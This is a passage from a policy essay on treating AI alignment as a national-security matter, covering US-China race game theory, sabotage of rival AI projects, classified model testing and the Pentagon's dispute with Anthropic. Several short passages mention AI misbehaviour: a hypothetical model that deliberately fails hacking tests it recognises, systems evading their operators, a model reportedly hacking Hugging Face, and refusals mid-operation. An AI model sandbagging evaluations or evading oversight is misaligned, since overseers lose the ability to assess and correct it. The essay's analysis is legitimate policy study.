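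If both are true, China has a strong reason to stop an American project before it is finished. It might attack data centers or chip factories with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, and hope to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk if China didn't understand the stakes, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but China would probably notice the energy use, the construction and the disappearance of researchers from public life. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a very close race, with no lead that would allow time for safety work. If China could steal the results, it would have less reason to attack, but the American lead would shrink.

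The second danger is loss of control. An AI strong enough to defeat every rival's army would also be strong enough to defeat the army of the country that owns it. An AI can give one country a decisive advantage only if it improves very fast, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up. But control is hardest when improvement is fast, since a method that works on one system may fail on a far more capable one a few weeks later.

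Even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators would threaten the country that built it. The few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. They could, for example, stage a coup, so American democracy would depend on their goodwill.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes that the other will. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

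| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States thinks there is a probability *p* that China will hold back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even quite unreliable inspections could support an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

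The result depends heavily on the payoffs, however. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would show restraint. If leaders valued winning alone at 12, they would race regardless of what they expected China to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders act on the payoffs they believe in, and national security claims affect those beliefs. Warnings that a race would be a disaster for both countries push leaders toward restraint, while promises of lasting military superiority push them toward racing.

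An agreement between the United States and China would have to come before either country was close to building a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build one and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops, with results it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would then go ahead, despite the danger to everyone.

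Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because the largest training projects need enormous data centers. They also expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI and be largely separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors could check for one without learning other secrets. That separation seems doubtful now that companies train their most powerful models to sell them to the public. An inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from a commercial one, possibly in the same building.

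### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat AI as a security matter, but they oppose a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They imagine it as a compound in the American desert, where many of the leading researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China could watch the compound by satellite and attack it before it was finished. Burying the data centers would take three to five times as long as building them above ground and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Burying them also would not keep out spies or hackers.

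Hendrycks and colleagues call the alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power would know that its rivals would disable any AI project that seemed likely to give it a monopoly or produce an uncontrollable AI. The rivals would start by spying, and might then secretly corrupt a training run so that the model performed badly. If that failed, they could openly hack the data center or its power supply, and as a last resort they could bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and only needs to be maintained carefully. They recommend that governments tell each other what would provoke an attack, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals don't mistake a data center running a chatbot for a threat and bomb it.

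If the threat worked, a national program would no longer lead to a race, because neither side could expect to finish first. Rendall and colleagues are not sure it would work. They doubt that cyberattacks could stop a determined country, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over a seemingly harmless computing project. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might take similar risks if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

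The threat also depends on both governments believing that a rival's project could destroy them, because a government that regards superintelligence as science fiction won't risk a war to prevent it. The same belief could start a race, and it seems optimistic to expect it to produce only caution. A country that expected sabotage might also hide its project across many sites, which would make it harder for its rival to tell whether an attack was necessary.

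### Is there a race anyway?

Advocates of the security framing can reply that the United States and China are already competing, so a safety program would add little to the rivalry. Companies in both countries would clearly compete even if no politician had ever mentioned national security. The governments are also competing for a general lead in technology, and Trump has declared that "whoever wins AI, wins". An official who believes that will not become much more hostile to China because of a safety program.

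There is less evidence of a race between governments to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither the United States nor China has the secrecy or the strict control of technology that surrounded nuclear weapons. China's public statements and behavior don't suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a strange choice in an all-out race. China could have a secret program, but on the public evidence a large American project might start this race instead of joining it.

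Supporters also reply that presidents and security officials are the people who negotiate arms control. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses, and in 1990 they issued a joint statement on making a nuclear first strike less tempting. Both governments treated nuclear weapons as a matter of survival throughout, and their security officials understood the weapons well enough to write workable limits. If only civilian scientists worried about losing control of AI, nobody with the authority to negotiate would be involved.

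This reply is persuasive about who should negotiate, but the timing is discouraging. The 1972 treaty came 27 years after Hiroshima, when both sides had built huge arsenals. On Kokotajlo's forecast, governments may have only about two years this time. Successful arms control is also rare. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who blame a basic problem with inspections. Inspections that reveal enough to prove a country is keeping its promise may also reveal military secrets it needs to protect.

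Both sides of the argument can cite American policy in 2026. The Pentagon has rejected "unilateral disarmament" in AI. Taken literally, this allows an agreement with China, because limits that bind both countries are not unilateral. But in practice the phrase makes any American precaution sound like a concession unless China has already taken the same one. This is a problem in a trust dilemma, where one side has to show restraint first.

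In September, however, the United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on AI, with their next exchange due by November, according to Axios. This supports the second reply, because an administration determined to lead in AI was also willing to discuss it with its main rival. But it is weak evidence that the rivalry has become safer. Meeting by November would show only that both governments wanted to keep talking. An agreement on inspections would be stronger evidence, because both would have to give something up.

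Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if broader agreements fail, because it would raise the chance that whoever reached superintelligence first knew how to align it. An American defense program could contribute by publishing its results, as GARD did with its testing tools, but its managers would have to be willing to let Chinese researchers use work the Pentagon had paid for.

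## What secrecy does to safety research

If the managers of a defense program want to keep a result from China, they have to keep it from most American researchers too, because anyone can read a published paper. Defense money doesn't always bring this secrecy. DARPA, for example, prefers open-source licenses for AI Forge. But officials are more likely to classify research as it gets closer to weapons or to a particular model's weaknesses, and much safety research consists of looking for those weaknesses.

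### One finding in a classified program

A team at a government laboratory might test a company's unreleased model and find that it can break into computer networks but deliberately fails hacking tests whenever it recognizes them as tests. Every laboratory that uses similar tests would want to know this, because its own models may be doing the same thing.

An official decides that the finding could harm national security if it leaked, and classifies it. Readers now need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it. The government normally grants clearances only to citizens, after an investigation that can take months. A few of the company's security staff may have clearances, but most of the engineers who trained the model probably don't, so somebody has to tell them what to fix without revealing what the team found.

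| Who | How they could learn of the finding | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The company that made the model | From cleared staff, or from a summary without details | Retrain or hold back the model, if the summary is specific enough |
| Another American AI company | Only if officials decide to tell it | Check its own models |
| A foreign institute such as UK AISI | Only if Washington shares it with London | Test other models, but not publish what it was told |
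| Members of Congress | In a closed briefing | Question officials, but not repeat the answers in public |
| University researchers and the public | Not at all, unless someone rediscovers it | Nothing until then |

The finding may also be wrong. Perhaps the testing software cut off the model's answers, and the researchers mistook this for deliberate failure. If they had published, a team in Toronto might have repeated the experiment with different software and seen no such effect. In the classified program, only cleared reviewers can check the result, and they will probably use the same software.

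Suppose that each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing the mistake. If five people read the report, there is a 59% chance that nobody notices. If fifty people read it, the chance is 0.5%. This assumes that reviewers think independently, and a handful of colleagues with similar training often don't, so the small group is probably even more likely to miss the error. (Publication doesn't guarantee fifty careful readers either, but it does allow them.)

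### Compartmentalization at Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. This policy, called compartmentalization, kept most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from learning that they were helping to make a bomb. The physicist Richard Feynman said in a lecture three decades later that the policy also nearly caused a disaster.

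The Army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb would need, and assumed the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium, so a much smaller amount dissolved in water could start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the danger when he saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution.

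Feynman then went to inspect the plant. On Robert Oppenheimer's advice, he told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety there unless the staff learned how the reaction worked. The officers agreed, and engineers redesigned the plant. They could have redesigned it much earlier if they had known a fact that the physicists at Los Alamos considered elementary.

Los Alamos itself was more open because Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss their work across divisions, since their problems often involved more than one. So a government can keep a laboratory secret from outsiders while letting its researchers share their work with each other, although this sharing also gives a spy inside the laboratory more to steal.

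The Manhattan Project relied on people whom a classified program might exclude today. Enrico Fermi, who led the construction of the first nuclear reactor, became an American citizen only in 1944, more than a year after the reactor started running. Security clearances now usually require citizenship, and under that rule he couldn't have held one when he built it. The same rule would keep many of the foreign researchers at American universities and companies out of a classified alignment program.

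### The Franck Report and the Szilárd petition

By the spring of 1945, some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were worried about what the bomb would do to the world after the war. Seven of them, led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, finished a report on June 11. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to observers from other countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

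Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so he left it with Stimson's office. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note pointing out that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Five days after Franck's committee finished, the government's four scientific advisers, including Compton, Fermi and Oppenheimer, wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The public first read the Franck Report in 1946, after the Army had removed some passages.

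Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the American bomb effort, wrote a petition to President Truman. Its final version, dated July 17, had 70 signatures, including his own. The signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had made detailed surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer discouraged colleagues from circulating it at Los Alamos. Szilárd sent it through official channels. Compton passed it to the Army on July 24, and it reached Stimson's office on August 1. Truman was in Germany at the time, and historians have found no evidence that he saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. When Szilárd tried to publish the petition later that month, the Army told him it was secret.

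The government's advisers did consider a demonstration, and an open debate would have told Japan about the bomb, so we can't conclude that secrecy decided the matter. But the scientists could lawfully appeal only to the people running the project. They couldn't ask outside physicists whether a demonstration was workable, and their petition had to go through people including Groves, who wanted to use the bomb.

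An AI researcher in a classified program would have somewhat better options. Federal law now lets government employees take some complaints about classified work to an inspector general or Congress, but these channels are mainly for lawbreaking, serious mismanagement and specific dangers. A researcher who thinks an alignment method will fail on the next model has a scientific disagreement with her boss, and an inspector general can't settle it. Other scientists might be able to, but she could go to prison for giving them classified details without permission.

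### Executive Order 14409

The United States now has a classified process for testing AI models, which covers hacking but not alignment. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find serious security flaws in software. President Trump responded on June 2 by signing *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies had to consult NIST and White House officials. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

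The second was a voluntary framework for early access. Developers can ask whether a model counts as covered, and can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Developers and the government choose those partners together. The order includes protections for the companies' confidential information, and this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

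The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and relies on money agencies already have. The order also has no rule for what happens if the government and a company still disagree after 30 days, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out. CISA has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, so fewer people can check the NSA's work.

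Before the framework existed, the government acted on a finding that outsiders couldn't examine. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which led to a 19-day shutdown for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the decision was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards. It objects that the decision wasn't based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The danger may have been real, but without published evidence, hospitals and banks that used the models couldn't judge whether it affected them.

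Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could hardly see the framework as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, also worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. If the rules were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had treated both companies the same way.

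### Rules that only some companies have seen

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. On August 4 officials reportedly met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to finalize the review process. It would cover only "closed" models, which the public can't download, according to an Axios report cited in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working out secret safety measures with companies, while technology firms pitched ideas to keep getting federal contracts.

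Five Democratic senators had already written to the administration on August 3, calling its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warning that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. In October two Democratic senators asked about industry influence on the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

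Democrats complained, and so did more than 25 organizations from left and right, which asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed it with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A small company might therefore train a model without knowing what would make the government want to review it.

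Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), citing the government's letter, describes one as a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed three exemptions for it, which cover classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations or legal advice.

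CAISI, the civilian office that tests models, has also become less open and perhaps less independent. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Testers have little protection from a superior who dislikes their results if those results are never published. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office.

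Foreign institutes also don't know whether they will have access to models. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the June order, warned that the 30-day period could shut out UK AISI and METR, an independent American group that tests AI models. Both are among the outsiders best able to notice a mistake by the NSA.

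### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary. If researchers find that a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous, they shouldn't publish the steps. If a model finds a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's operators need time to fix it before attackers hear about it. Model weights need protection too, because a thief who copies them has the whole model and can try to remove its safeguards.

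Tests are also more useful when their contents are secret. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass, and published questions can end up in training data by accident. Evaluators would soon learn little from an NSA test that every company had seen.

Secrecy may also serve intelligence purposes. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the process is mainly meant to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could help it both carry out and stop cyberattacks. The government would want to keep that work private. The column also argues that the government may not be hiding much, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That is reassuring about the government's motives, but if its methods are still crude, outside criticism would be especially useful.

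Companies may show officials more if they can do so in confidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies that join the framework could face probing questions about how they built a model and what their own tests found. But confidentiality doesn't require classification. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to new models and included no provision for public transparency. A nondisclosure agreement can protect a trade secret while letting a foreign-born engineer or a British institute work on the problem.

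The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting all this information in government systems also creates a new target for thieves. Classification makes the information harder to steal, but Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its strict rules.

### What needs to be classified

Secrecy would also cause problems within companies by excluding most of their staff. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out that most people at AI laboratories have no clearances. If the threshold for review is secret, the researchers training a model won't know whether it applies to them. De Mooy shows that export-control officials solved a similar problem decades ago. They published the encryption strengths and processor speeds that brought a product under the rules, but kept their assessment methods classified.

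Samuel Hammond, who proposed the Manhattan Project for AI safety, has suggested that the NSA write a secret test and let anyone submit a model through a portal to get a score. Companies already publish results from dangerous-capability tests without revealing the questions. Keeping the questions secret conceals much less than the administration is concealing.

| Information | Does it need to be secret? | Reason |
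|---|---|---|
| Steps for making a pathogen or attacking an unrepaired system | Yes, and often classified | An attacker could use them directly |
| Model weights and the details of how a company guards them | Yes, but company secrecy may be enough | A thief could use them |
| The questions in a test | Yes, but a nondisclosure agreement may be enough | Developers could train models to pass |
| The kinds of ability that bring a model under review | No | Developers need to know before they start training |
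| How many reviews took place, how long they lasted and how they ended | No | Congress can't judge the program without this |
| A general failure, such as a model hiding its abilities | Usually not | Other developers' models may have it too |
| A method for making models safer | Usually not | An accident anywhere could harm everyone |

The last two rows matter most for alignment research and are also the most debatable. A technique for detecting hidden behavior may teach someone how to hide it better, and a method that makes a model more reliable may make it a better weapon. But in the hypothetical case of the model that failed tests on purpose, officials could classify the attacks it could carry out and still warn every laboratory that models may fail tests they recognize.

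Advocates who tell Congress that alignment is a national security problem give up the easiest argument for keeping alignment research open. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbade officials to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security". Advocates could ask Congress to require openness when it funds the program, because afterwards the officials who decide what to release may be the ones whose mistakes a release would reveal.

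## How military customers change what counts as safety

Even if a defense program published all its results, the Pentagon would decide which failures its researchers tried to prevent. Suppose an army buys an AI system that picks out enemy vehicles in drone footage. The army will gladly pay engineers to keep the system from mistaking a tractor for a tank, breaking down in battle or taking orders from a hacker. It is less likely to pay them to ask whether the army should be bombing a village at all, or whether the police might later use the same system to follow protesters.

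A military customer mainly wants a system that reliably carries out the operator's orders. A broader definition of safety also covers whether the orders are acceptable, how people use the system and how it affects outsiders.

| Event | If safety means carrying out orders reliably | On the wider idea of safety |
|---|---|---|
| The system fires on its own side | A serious failure | A serious failure |
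| An enemy corrupts its training data | A serious failure | A serious failure |
| It pursues a goal of its own and evades its operators | A serious failure | A serious failure |
| It refuses a lawful order in battle | A serious failure | Either a failure or a safeguard that worked |
| It follows a lawful order to compile files on millions of citizens | A success | A serious harm |
| A few officials use obedient systems to escape democratic control | Not a technical failure | A serious harm |
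| A rival country loses control of its own system | The rival's problem, unless it spreads | A danger to everyone |

Military funding would probably increase research on friendly fire, sabotage and runaway systems, but do little about surveillance or the concentration of power. Military lawyers ask whether an order is lawful, but that job is separate from making the system work.

Part of alignment research fits the military definition of safety well, because every commander wants a machine that does what people intend. The disagreement is over whose intentions it should follow. In AI Forge's challenges, for example, the intent usually belongs to an "operator". If researchers made a system perfectly obedient to its operator, the army could consider the problem solved, but the army's critics would then worry about what the operator might do with it.

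### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

In 2025 Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes. Neither institute is part of the armed forces, but the renamings are a useful test of whether a security label narrows what an institute works on.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute, then AI Security Institute (February 2025) | AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025) |
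| Remit in 2023 | All risks from advanced AI, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control | Standards for safety, security and testing, and for identifying AI-generated content |
| Remit after the change | Risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, hidden dangers in foreign models, and resisting foreign regulation of American companies |
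| Some of the work since | The Alignment Project, tests of whether models can copy themselves, and a large experiment on political persuasion | An evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, and research on how attackers hijack AI agents |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but also said its work wouldn't change. He was mostly right that the work wouldn't change. His announcement didn't list loss of control among its examples of danger, but five months later the institute launched a fund for alignment research. It also kept studying how AI affects ordinary people, as in the persuasion experiment, which involved nearly 77,000 of them. Britain lost some work on social harms because of the new name, but apparently none on the largest risks.

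The American change went further. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced it, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, published that autumn, found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on the American models it tested. That is worth knowing, but it shows only that the Chinese models are worse, not whether the American ones are safe enough. Because the commerce secretary wants CAISI to help American companies win, it has more reason to compare their models with Chinese ones than to check whether the American models are safe enough.

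The word "security" alone doesn't determine what an institute studies. Both governments dropped bias as a research topic and kept weapons and hacking, but only the British government went on to fund a large alignment research program. The difference seems to come from what ministers wanted.

### The AI Now Institute's complaint

Some safety engineers think the AI safety movement has helped to lower military standards. Khlaaf and West (2025) make this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry. They call the process "safety revisionism".

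A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop ways to calculate the risks of nuclear technology. He thought engineers should measure a risk but leave society to decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk that people accept in everyday life.

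Once a threshold exists, engineers have to show that a system meets it in a particular use. One common scale for safety equipment has four levels. Equipment at the highest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and equipment at the lowest may fail up to once in ten. An AI system that misidentified 5% of vehicles would reach only the lowest level.

Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and safety organizations have replaced this method with a weaker one while keeping its vocabulary. A "safety case" used to be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system was acceptably safe for one purpose. In AI it may now be an argument that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", with no number attached and no particular use specified. An official who hears that a model has a safety case may believe it has passed the kind of examination an aircraft passes. Talk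 of an arms race with China and of existential risk then becomes a reason to adopt AI quickly and skip the older tests.

They give the example of Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a framework for evaluating large AI models. When it ended in 2024, the Pentagon launched a new unit for rapid experiments and released few details about testing. They also describe the Israeli army's use of AI to recommend targets in Gaza, despite evidence that the systems were inaccurate.

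The main American military standard for this kind of work is MIL-STD-882. Khlaaf and West mention it only in a footnote, as an example of a standard that sets thresholds for acceptable risk, but its text weakens their case somewhat. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), acceptable risk is whatever the responsible official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation." Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a matrix turns the two into a level of risk:

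| Probability | Catastrophic: at least one death, or $10 million in losses | Critical: permanent partial disability, or $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent or probable | High | High |
| Occasional | High | Serious |
| Remote | Serious | Medium |
| Improbable, generally below one in a million | Medium | Medium |

The responsible official can accept a risk rated "High" once the people who will use the system agree in writing. A program can also get approval to use its own risk matrix. The military therefore never had a fixed limit for AI companies to lower. It did have a procedure that required engineers to look for hazards, write them down and name the person who accepted the risk, and losing that would still be serious.

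The standard is also poorly suited to the risks that worry alignment researchers. Its top severity category starts at a single death and has no upper limit. A three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, Arthur Compton's limit, would therefore get the same "Serious" rating as an equal chance of killing one soldier. Preventing human extinction requires a different scale, so some departures from military practice are legitimate.

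Khlaaf and West are least convincing when they dismiss loss of control as speculation. They wrote before one of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Their preferred method, which examines each system in its intended use, would also miss a model that escaped during testing, before it had a use. But they are right that "the model didn't misbehave in our tests" is a much weaker claim than the ones engineers make about brakes and reactors.

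### Hegseth's strategy

Events in early 2026 were a better test of the claim that an arms race lowers standards. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War. It was one of three coordinated memos that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wanted the armed forces to have new AI models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He told officials to measure how fast they deployed AI, how much people used it and how much it helped their missions,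 and to base future funding mainly on the last two. The word "safety" doesn't appear in the memo's six pages, although it also has a classified annex.

The memo also said the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Hegseth gave officials 180 days, or until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

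This strongly supports half of Khlaaf and West's argument. Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, used a race to justify accepting more risk, and he named alignment as one of the things that could wait. The evidence doesn't support the other half, because he put speed first without mentioning existential risk or relying on a redefined safety case. Khlaaf and West could reply that the industry's own warnings about China had made his argument easier to accept. They cite a January 2025 article on keeping America's AI lead that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped to write. A year later, Anthropic became the main obstacle to Hegseth's plan.

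### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic would not let the government use its model, Claude, to spy on Americans en masse or to kill without a human decision. It was otherwise a willing supplier. The armed forces ran Claude on classified systems and reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("The conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude").

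Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating over the limits since late 2025. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the official in charge of Pentagon research, emailed Amodei on January 14, after weeks of delay and five days after Hegseth's memo. In February Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove the restrictions, and Amodei refused. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered, legally bought data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

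President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The label is normally for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and it barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break in late February. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and said it had kept the same two limits. But the contract language it published barred its models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force and doesn't ban autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI also kept its own safety filters and planned to involve employees with security clearances. Within days, after public criticism,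 it added plainer language against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

The two companies may have wanted similar outcomes. Anthropic asked for a promise that would hold even where the law didn't apply, whereas OpenAI relied mostly on the law and on technical controls. OpenAI gave up little if the law is good enough, but Amodei argued that the law on surveillance is inadequate.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding the designation under one of the laws "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for "arrogance", according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). The Pentagon may still buy from somebody else. But according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can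 stop buying Claude* (2026), the ruling stops the government from turning a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company.

A month later the Pentagon won the other case. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on September 25 by a vote of two to one. This case involved a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that the law doesn't require a supplier to have bad intentions, while the dissenting judge thought it did. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that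 people could die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable.

Some of this evidence was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, and that Anthropic had already fixed the refusals. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, but any AI developer trains its models and could send updates.

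The court allowed officials to treat a company's safety restrictions as a threat to the nation. Advocates of national security funding hope officials will see unsafe AI as the threat instead. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the decision is likely to matter beyond Anthropic, because the government could use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions get in the way of an operation. A company that wants to write such limits into its contract now has to consider that it could lose every customer that does defense work.

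On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The company argues that the decision lets the Pentagon punish American firms for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

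A settlement looks unlikely for now. The administration and Anthropic resolved a separate dispute over export controls at the end of June, but in November the Pentagon told reporters that it had stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and the management of battles. Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic says it insisted on, so the sides disagree about which limits are in dispute.

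The military had also used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. This could show that the model was reliable enough all along, but it could equally show why the Pentagon was worried, since it had come to depend on a product whose maker might object to the next operation.

The dispute could affect safety research too. Michael, who treats Anthropic's restrictions as a danger, also oversees DARPA, the agency running AI Forge. If the ban covers DARPA's agreements with universities, which is unclear, a team might be unable to use AI Forge money to study Claude, one of the most capable models available.

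### Why armed forces want reliability

The Pentagon has serious arguments for its position. A missile crew may have no time to work around a refusal by its software, and a refusal at the wrong moment could kill people just as a misfire could. The democratic argument is that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and few people would want an arms manufacturer to approve each operation.

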